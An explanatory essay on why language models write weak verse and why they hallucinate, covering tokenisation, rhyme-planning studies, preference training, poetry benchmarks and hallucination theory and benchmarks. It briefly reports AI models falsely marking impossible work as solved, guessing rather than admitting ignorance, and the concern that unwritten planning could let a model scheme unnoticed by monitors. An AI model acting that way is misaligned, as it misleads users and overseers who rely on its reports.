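Before a model processes any text, software replaces each token with a number that gives its place in the vocabulary. In a made-up example, "rough" is number 8,214, "tough" is 30,977 and "though" is 2,050. The model looks up a long list of values for each number and does all its calculations with those lists. The number 8,214 doesn't indicate that "rough" has five letters and one syllable, or that it rhymes with "tough" but not with "though". A model can learn such facts only from text that reveals them, such as rhymed poems, pronouncing dictionaries and complaints about English spelling.

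Metre is harder than rhyme. To tell whether a line is iambic pentameter, a model needs to know how many syllables each word has and where the stress falls, and to keep count across the line. Tokens often divide long words in places that don't match the syllables. Words with the same spelling can also be stressed differently, as in "a record" and "to record". A model that handles only text can't check the metre by saying the line aloud and listening, as a person can.

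If tokens are the problem, models should do much better at counting things that tokens show directly, such as line breaks. In *Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira tested two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The models almost always complied when asked for a poem of four, seven or eight lines, but almost always failed when asked for four lines of 8, 10 or 13 syllables each. Checkers found at least one line of the wrong length in all 693 of Llama's first drafts and in 673 of Gemma's 693.

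Those figures overstate the failure rate, because the checkers miscounted too. The best checker, a rule-based program called Erato, got 76% of lines right in a trial on published poems. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject about two-thirds of perfect four-line poems (1 − 0.76⁴). Still, it is striking that none of Llama's drafts passed.

Models can now reliably write English haiku in lines of five, seven and five syllables, but Ben Glaser, a scholar of poetic metre at Yale, says in *TrochAIc* (2025) that they cannot reliably write a version with six, eight and six. Someone who could count syllables would find the two about equally easy. Glaser thinks models have absorbed the word sequences of the many haiku online without learning what a syllable is. He gives no success rates for the altered haiku, so the claim needs a proper test, and a model with time to reason might do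 better.

Chinese verse removes part of the difficulty, since each character is one syllable. In *PoeTone*, Qu, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked 18 models to write *Songci*, lyrics with fixed patterns of line length, tone and rhyme. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo kept to the patterns best, scoring 82%. Given only a basic request, the Chinese model Qwen3-8B scored 60%, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which is almost nine times as large, scored 36%. Qu and colleagues think that Llama's tokens suit Chinese badly and that it saw too little Chinese poetry in training. Their results can't separate these causes, but they show that a larger model doesn't necessarily keep to the patterns better.

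### Writing in one direction

Rhyme also suffers because a model has to finalize each token before it writes the next. Suppose it has written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and needs a second line that rhymes. If it accounts for the rhyme only at the end of the line, there may be no rhyming word that makes sense there. It must then sacrifice either the rhyme or the meaning, unless it has a private draft it can revise.

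Forms with repeated end-words are harder. After the first stanza, each line of a sestina must end with a word set in that stanza, and an error in one stanza can put later ones out of order. Length alone also makes a faultless poem much less likely. If a model got each line right 95% of the time, independently, it would write a faultless 14-line sonnet in 49% of attempts (0.95¹⁴) but a faultless 39-line sestina in only 14% (0.95³⁹). A flawed sestina is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand how sestinas work.

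In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, plans rhymes in advance. They had expected it to improvise them. They used a method that breaks the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to become active for a particular concept. Given the carrot line, the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

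This activity might have been a side effect, so the researchers interfered with it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" feature helped produce the comparison "like a". But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model sometimes improvised.

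Later work on open models, whose internals anyone can study, found less consistent evidence of planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) took a model's internal state at the line break of one couplet and put it into a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the second lines then switched to the first couplet's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did. A simple program could read information about the coming rhyme from these two models' states at the line break, but that information had little effect on the second line. The models instead kept referring back to the last word of the first line as they wrote, so they could rhyme without storing a plan at the line break.

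A stricter test of planning is whether a model shapes the words leading up to its target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" over "a" because the next word is "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did this consistently. When writing couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Swapping the model's state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was swapped. Jacopin calls this a limit on where Anthropic's result applies and does not claim to refute it.

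Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) credit models with planning more readily. In *What's the plan?*, they report signs of implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as planning. Ma and Rui note that in most of these models, the place where an intervention could change the rhyme was the last word of the first line. A model that uses that word to prepare for a rhyme is looking ahead in some sense, but it needn't have chosen a particular rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it starts the second line.

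So neither writing one token at a time nor producing a bad rhyme shows that a model can't plan. But the planning in these experiments is very modest. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, which tells us little about projects that last for weeks. Hanna and Ameisen were interested in such planning partly because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme unnoticed by people who monitor its text.

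### How training narrows style

Models often get the basic shape of a form right but reuse the same stanza type and vocabulary. Walsh, Preus and Gronski, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), compared 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms and styles, with about 3,700 poems by people. GPT-4's sonnets nearly always had 14 lines, and its sestinas typically had the correct 39. But 60% of its stanzas were quatrains (four-line stanzas), compared with 17% of the human ones. When asked for a limerick about social commentary, it wrote five rhymed quatrains. Both models made heavy use of "we" and "our", and of words such as "heart", "embrace", "echo" and "whisper".

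Glaser found a similar sameness in the rhythm of individual lines. He compared GPT-4o's pentameter with more than 100,000 lines from the eighteenth century, a period with a reputation for regularity. Three unstressed syllables in a row occurred in 41% of the old lines but in only 5% of GPT-4o's unrhymed ones. When he asked for a standard variation, a foot with its stress reversed, reversed feet became less common. The two complaints about poems may be connected, because a model that is bad at judging stress can best avoid metrical mistakes by using well-worn iambic phrases, which are dull.

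Preference training could narrow style further. In this stage of training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more probable. Even a mild preference can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical treatment, the ideal result of training is to multiply the odds of one style against another by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β),

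where *p* is the share of comparisons that the style wins, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour (a smaller β allows more change). Suppose that a model writes rhymed quatrains half the time and raters prefer them in 60% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 58 to 1, and 98% of the poems become rhymed quatrains. Four raters in ten wanted something else and almost never get it. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the pull is in the same direction.

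The evidence that this happened to chatbots' verse is indirect, because neither Glaser nor Walsh and colleagues compared one model before and after preference training. Glaser also blames the supply of digitised, out-of-copyright verse and the narrow tasks that developers use in training. He did show that further training can loosen a model's stiff metre. After he trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of successive lines from *Paradise Lost*, it began to run sentences over the ends of lines and to vary its pauses, as Milton does. When it was only told to write like Milton, the same model kept pausing after the fourth syllable and stopped at the end of every line.

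### Readers who liked the poems

Whether a dull poem counts as a failure depends on who reads it. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They then had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, imitate each poet and kept the first five poems it produced. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling the human poems from the generated ones. A separate group judged the poems on 14 qualities and tended to prefer the generated ones.

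Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, replied that the poems are easy to tell apart. Of the 49 imitations that didn't copy Chaucer, 42 were in four-line stanzas, and all but two had a plain alternating beat. Davis proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule gets about 88% of the poems right, though it misattributes the real Shakespeare sonnets to ChatGPT. He found at most one original thought or phrase in the imitations, and some lines that made no sense, such as "And felt the world amass".

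These findings are compatible. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of the ratings, which is that the machine's poems were easier to understand. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and they often complained that the human poems didn't make sense. Davis adds that they might have rated Kipling or Frost higher than Eliot and Plath. His rule shows that the poems differ in form, but readers who have never learned to look for that difference can't use it. If the people rating a chatbot's answers resemble these readers, preference training will push its verse towards the qualities Davis dislikes.

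### POEMetric

*POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026), published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, is the largest comparison of models with human poets to include expert judges. The researchers collected 203 human poems in seven forms: 95 ballads, 71 sonnets, 12 villanelles, 9 ghazals, 7 sestinas, 6 limericks and 3 pantoums. For each poem, they wrote a prompt giving its form, theme and, where relevant, metre and rhyme scheme. Thirty models answered every prompt once, producing 6,090 poems.

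A rule-based program checked the poems' form. A sonnet or ballad passed if at least 70% of it fitted the required metre and rhyme scheme. The more rigid forms also had to follow their own pattern, such as the repeated end-words of a sestina. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.50, meaning half its poems passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged all the poems on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave its own an average of 4.26 for form, the highest of any model. The two form scores are compatible because the program's is the share of poems that passed, while the judge's is the average of how strongly it agreed that the poems followed their instructions. A poem that narrowly fails the program's check might still get a 4 from the judge.

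The judge gave the human poems 4.22 for overall quality and those by the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 3.20. The scores for particular qualities show where the poems differ.

| Quality (AI judge, out of 5) | Human poets | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 3.82 | 3.85 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 4.49 | 4.30 | 0.19 |
| Literary devices | 4.67 | 4.38 | 0.29 |
| Emotional resonance | 4.06 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
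| Creativity | 4.02 | 3.31 | 0.71 |
| Idiosyncrasy | 3.95 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Overall quality | 4.22 | 3.20 | 1.02 |

DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched the poets on vocabulary and came close on imagery. The largest gap by far was in idiosyncrasy, the sense that a particular person wrote the poem, which is what we would expect if the model's style had narrowed.

Seven experts, including professional poets and literary academics, rated a subset of 58 poems, 13 of them by humans. They were stricter about overall quality than the AI judge, giving the human poems 3.46 and DeepSeek-R1's 2.40, but the gap of 1.06 was almost the same as the AI judge's.

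The study's design has several weaknesses, some of which favour the models and others the human poets. The comparison of form is unfair to the models because Li and colleagues started with 1,309 human poems and kept only the 16% in which their program detected a regular pattern. Many of the rejected poets were no doubt breaking the rules on purpose. Even so, a pass rate of 0.50 doesn't show that models are worse than poets at keeping to a form.

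The models also had only one attempt each, at default settings and with no chance to revise, which is very little elicitation. The poets had presumably redrafted their poems, and editors and anthologists had then selected them. These differences could explain part of the quality gap, though it is hard to say how much.

Another weakness is that the judge, Gemini, was also a competitor. It identified 80 of the 203 human poems, by recalling the text or recognising the poet's style, and may have scored some of them on reputation. The experts recognised only one of the 13 human poems they judged and still preferred the human work, so fame can't explain the whole gap. Gemini also didn't rank itself first for quality. In general, AI judges seem more likely to overrate machine verse than to underrate it. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma,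 Yao and Haensch, 2025) found that six open models overrated machine-written poems that broke the strict rules of Tang verse. Even so, agreement between Gemini and the experts was only moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

The most serious limitation for a reader in December 2026 is the age of the models, which range from GPT-3.5 to models from 2025. POEMetric gives good evidence that the models of early 2025, writing a single draft, produced verse that experts found markedly weaker than good human verse, but it can't show whether this is still true of current models.

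### Feedback and redrafting

If a model can't tell how its own lines sound, a program that counts syllables might make up for it. In Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira's experiment, the program Erato identified which lines had the wrong number of syllables and by how much, then prompted the model for a new poem, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In 76% of cases, every line of Llama's final poem was the right length. But Llama often fixed the length by adding or swapping words at the ends of lines, where the rhymes are. Over all its repairs, the share of lines that rhymed with another line fell from 0.70 to 0.18. Gemma rewrote whole pairs of lines and kept its rhymes (0.88 before, 0.89 after), but its syllable counts improved much less. Neither model had been asked to rhyme, so Llama was arguably following its instructions.

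Larger models make similar trade-offs. In *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, Klumpp (2026) had five models translate Shakespeare's 154 sonnets into German. When Klumpp gave GPT-4o its translations back and asked for better form, the metre improved to about the level of published human translators. The rhyme also improved but remained below that level, and some lines became ungrammatical or incomprehensible. When GPT-5 was told to keep the form, about two-thirds of its translations rhymed at least two pairs of words on identical sounds, which German poets usually treat as a mistake.

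Asking a model to think aloud before it writes does not always help. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored 79% when simply asked for a poem and 71% when it had to set out the rules of the *Songci* first. The models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, much as ChatGPT defined metre for Deutsch but couldn't produce it.

The most recent evidence is a single case. In March 2026, for *Human Perception at a Red Light*, Gwern Branwen asked GPT-5.4 Pro to improve on a published poem about a child playing a street piano. The model sketched ten versions and developed the best three. Three rival models criticised them, and GPT-5.4 Pro revised them again. Branwen thought the revisions helped, and he preferred one of the results to the human original, but he still judged all three "good, but not memorable". In his view, tight constraints and redrafting raise the minimum quality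 of machine poetry but not the maximum, because each round polishes existing lines and nothing from outside the poem forces a new idea into it.

All fourteen lines of the final sonnet have ten syllables, and the rhyme scheme is correct. One rhyme pairs "wait" with "weight", the same fault that Klumpp found in GPT-5. The boy also "shouts in bold", which doesn't mean much and is there to rhyme with "gold". This poem was chosen and much revised, so it can't give a success rate, but it shows that a model from early 2026 could keep a form that ChatGPT had failed to keep in Deutsch's conversation. The remaining faults were mostly in the quality of the writing rather than the form. None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026.

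### Scanning a flawed stanza

One of Llama's attempts at a poem is weak for several reasons. Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira had asked for four lines of eight syllables about a router, the device that directs internet traffic. In the first draft, the first line had seven syllables and the last two had nine each. Erato reported this, and Llama tried again. Here is the second attempt, with / for a stressed syllable and x for an unstressed one.

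| Line | Stress | Syllables | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers humming loud at night | / x / x / x / | 7 | One syllable short |
| Connecting wires to the light | x / x / x / x / | 8 | None, if "wires" has two syllables |
| Data packets flowing free now | / x / x / x / / | 8 | No longer rhymes with the next line |
| Internet access for all me | / x x / x x / / | 8 | Ungrammatical |

The first line originally ended "in the night". When told that the line needed another syllable, Llama replaced "in the" with "loud at", which also has two syllables. This looks like an effect of tokens. Llama had the right syllable total but no reliable way to tell which words would add the missing syllable. To test this, someone could give it the line already split into syllables and see whether the repair succeeds.

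The third line originally ended with "fast and free", which rhymed with "you and me". The new ending has the right number of syllables but doesn't rhyme, probably because the feedback mentioned only syllables. Repeating the request with rhyme included would show whether Llama can manage both. The fourth line had to lose a syllable, and Llama kept "me" at the end but made the line ungrammatical, even though "me" no longer rhymed with anything. Writing from left to right may have contributed, since Llama could no longer change "now" when it reached "me".

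The stanza is also dull, which a syllable counter can't detect. A humming machine and a rhyme of "night" with "light" are among the first things anyone would think of. To look for the cause, one could ask the model for twenty poems on the subject, then ask for twenty more from a version that had not gone through preference training. If the second set were much more varied, the best explanation would be that preference training had narrowed the model's style.

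### Which causes reach beyond verse

Language models' trouble with sound mostly affects verse and related tasks, such as song lyrics, puns and spelling puzzles. Whether a computer program runs correctly or a proof is valid doesn't depend on how its words sound.

Writing from start to finish without revising can damage any long piece of work, including code and mathematics. Models that reason privately, run their programs and edit the results can avoid much of the damage. People who judge a chatbot by its poems often see a first draft, and they may overestimate how much the lack of revision affects other kinds of work.

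Narrowed style is a more general problem. It would hurt any work that is valuable because it departs from what others have done, which might include choosing a research problem or thinking of an unusual hypothesis, but it would do little harm where users want a conventional answer, as in most programming. We can't tell from poems how far the problem extends, because preference training may have affected verse more than technical work, which often has a right answer to reward.

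The difficulty of meeting several demands at once probably affects the widest range of tasks. Klumpp suggests that the trade-offs in translating sonnets may appear in other tasks where the requirements interact. Software is an obvious example, because fixing one fault can easily introduce another. Programmers guard against this with automatic tests that rerun after every change, but the tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Similarly, nobody had asked Erato to check the rhymes in the router stanza.

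## Finding the cause when models hallucinate

A chatbot that invents a journal article and one that miscounts the letters in a word both make a false statement, but the two mistakes may have little else in common. Researchers disagree about whether both are hallucinations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for claims that neither the model's training nor the documents in its prompt can support, and treats a wrong sum as a reasoning error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes wrong letter counts. Under either definition, the cause of a false statement determines whether it reveals anything about the model's other abilities.

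| Kind of false statement | Example | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of recall | A wrong birthday for a little-known person | The fact was rare or absent in training, and the model guessed | Give credit for "I don't know", or let the model search |
| Error of reasoning | Advice to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away | The model had the relevant facts and didn't apply them | Ask about each fact separately |
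| Invented source | A dissertation title that nobody used, or a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain | A guess, in the form of a reference | Find the work, then read the passage |
| False report of completed work | An impossible engineering problem marked "solved" | Pressure to finish, or a form with no better option | Compare the report with the work |

One answer can combine several of these. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none of the titles or years was right. The failure of recall produced invented sources. Such inventions still cause trouble outside the laboratory, although the best models now make them much less often. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving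 AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

### Why writing is harder than judging

A "base model" is a model that has finished only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as a judge that accepts statements whose probability is above some cutoff. If the model judges many statements wrongly, it must also write many invalid ones.

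To make this exact, they test the judge on a mixture. Half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. With |V| possible valid statements and |E| possible errors, the cutoff is 1/|E|, and

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

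The judge can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model writes errors more than a tenth of the time. If the valid statements the judge rejects make up a fifth of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts about a fifth of its output below the cutoff. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors fill the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the judge's test.

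The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people in its questions and has no information about the others, so it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each guessed date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the judge rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. The judge therefore gets 20% of the valid half wrong and none of the invalid half, which is 10% overall. The bound is 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

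Kalai and colleagues disagree with popular explanations, including Voss's, that attribute hallucination to next-word prediction. Their bound applies to any method of matching the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it works word by word.

The same bound covers cases where a pattern exists but the model is too weak to learn it. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time when both are equally common. A better model removes this kind of error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

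### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will get such facts wrong. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should give wrong birthdays at least roughly 20% of the time.

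In this result, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others never appeared at all. A model can only guess when it answers questions about those missing facts. The result does not mean that models forget whatever they have seen only once, and they may remember some of it perfectly well.

The full theorem subtracts several corrections from the 20%, including one of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples, which weakens the bound a great deal, but only about half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

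Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, others about things the researchers had made up. The models usually declined to answer about the invented items but often gave wrong answers about the obscure ones, which suggests that rare facts cause more hallucination than nonexistent ones. The researchers suspect that a few traces of a fact in the training text are enough to prompt a guess.

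### How grading rewards a guess

Further training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare their models discourage abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains while the other guesses and gets four right. On a test that only counts right answers, the guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60, although it has also made 36 false statements. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 28 and the other would still score 60.

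Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the effect on a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

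| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. The top row shows right-or-wrong grading, where a guess is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right.

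This shows that guessing earns higher scores on most tests, but it doesn't show how closely developers' training follows the tests. The incentives have also begun to change. Raschka writes in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of the index, a widely quoted ranking of models, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and another 5% to not hallucinating on that test. Even a 5% weight might matter to a company competing for first place.

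### What the inevitability proofs assume

Several researchers have proved that language models must hallucinate. Their results don't apply to every possible chatbot, though people often quote them as if they did.

The best-known proof is by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns facts that follow no pattern and a calibrated model that receives no prompts and cannot express uncertainty. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that this framework also has no independent notion of truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, and a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to anything else. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out.

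Kalai and colleagues also discuss proofs with different assumptions. Some show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Others rely on problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. A model that always gives an answer to such problems will sometimes be wrong.

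A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By their bound, it can't be a calibrated model of ordinary text, but a finished chatbot doesn't have to be one. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, and less well afterwards.

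Checking answers helps for a related reason. The minimum error rate depends on how badly a system judges whether answers are valid, so a search engine or calculator that improves its judgement lowers that rate. Searching doesn't guarantee better judgement, since a system can find the right document and misread it.

The proofs do establish a trade-off. The database with a calculator would be useless for most purposes, and any system that attempts more questions from memory risks more errors. That gives some support to the claim that hallucination will last, but only for a model that has to answer everything without looking anything up.

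### Three tests with different denominators

Most of the recent figures come from three tests, whose percentages measure different things. A lower percentage is better on the first two tests, and a higher one is better on the third.

| Test | What the headline figure counts | Out of what | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Wrong answers | Responses that were not correct, including abstentions | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) |
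| HalluHard | Claims that their cited source doesn't support, or whose source doesn't exist | Checkable claims (for coding, whole responses) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 4.5 with web search) |
| Humanity's First Exam | Groups of four related prompts on which every try succeeded | All 136 groups | 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The company's page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the hallucination rate as

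wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Suppose one model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50%. Another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60, so its rate is only 25% even though it gave twice as many wrong answers.

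Journalists often overlook which questions a hallucination rate covers. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that was still unreleased in November, hallucinated on 4.2% of the factual questions it didn't get right, but Voss reported this as 4.2% of all factual questions. Voss also says the model got at least 45% right, so its wrong answers can't have been more than about 2.3% of the total (0.042 × 55%).

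HalluHard makes abstaining much harder. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge looked up a sample of the claims and read the sources in full where it could. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and marked down the whole response if it found any. The overall average therefore mixes rates per claim with rates per response.

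Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0%, and search halved it. Search helped models cite the right sources far more than it helped them report what those sources say. On the questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 28.1% of claims without search and 6.4% with it. But even with search, the source failed to support 51.6% of its claims. One reason is that many papers are PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. The judge also agreed with human annotators about the contents of sources only 87.9% of the time. The results date from February 2026, so they don't cover today's leading models.

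Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) covers more than hallucination and is close to being a standard test of visible failures. The researchers collected embarrassing model mistakes that people share on social media, such as miscounted objects and misread signs, then wrote 544 easy prompts of the same sort in groups of four close variants. They kept the first prompt in a group only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once and a failure would look absurd.

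The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed on every try in a group. Most of a drop like that is expected, because four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader at 92.4% and says it fails nearly 8% of the time. That 8% is the share of groups with at least one failure, and the model's failure rate on single prompts is much lower. Across the 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which has little to do with inventing facts.

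### Whether hallucination falls as capability rises

More capable models hallucinate less on HalluHard, at least within one company's range, as we would expect if hallucination measured distance from general capability. Without search, the hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The rates for Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models, from least to most capable, were 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%.

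Results on AA-Omniscience look very different. In June 2026 *Bigger models are not the way*, a post on a programmer's blog (arrowtsx, 2026), quoted version 1 hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that ranked slightly below it in general capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was at 94% and Claude Fable 5 at 48%. The post concluded that large models learn to always have an answer. But a few months later Gemini 4 Carbon, which is not a small model, had one of the lowest rates on the benchmark's new version.

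Converting the rates into shares of all questions makes the comparison fairer. The accuracy figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis, and those for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from the newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The share of wrong answers for Fable 5.2 follows from its net score of 67, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

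| Model | Test version | Hallucination rate | Correct answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 88% | 54% | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 86% | 57% | about 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 28% | – | at most 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 4.2% | at least 45% | at most 2.3% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it entered the ranking, but it also made up answers to most of the questions it couldn't answer. GLM-5.2 did give fewer wrong answers, so the blog was partly right, but the difference was smaller than it looks from their hallucination rates of 86% and 28%. Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy and the highest net score on the current version, despite a hallucination rate more than ten times Gemini 4 Carbon's.

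Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models. Artificial Analysis recorded that MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at one stage had the lowest rate on version 1, at 1%. On version 1.1, another very small model has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Models of this size can hold relatively few facts, so they presumably reach such rates by declining most questions they can't answer.

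So the AA-Omniscience rate mainly measures a model's willingness to abstain, which developers can change without adding much knowledge or skill. Google's drop from 88% to 4.2% looks more like a change in how its models behave when they are unsure than a huge gain in capability, though the two versions of the test aren't comparable and Gemini 4 is also a stronger model in other ways. HalluHard tracks capability better, probably because its long answers with citations leave little room to abstain. For evidence about capability, the first figures to check are accuracy and wrong answers as a share of all questions, because even the most knowledgeable model in the world could have a high AA-Omniscience rate.

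### Do models have a stable picture of the world?

Some researchers, including Marcus, think language models hallucinate because they lack the fairly stable picture of the world that a person consults. In their view, a model has only a mass of associations and states as fact whichever one the prompt happens to trigger. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues fits this description. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The model would have repeated one date if it had a settled belief, or declined if it could tell that it had none.

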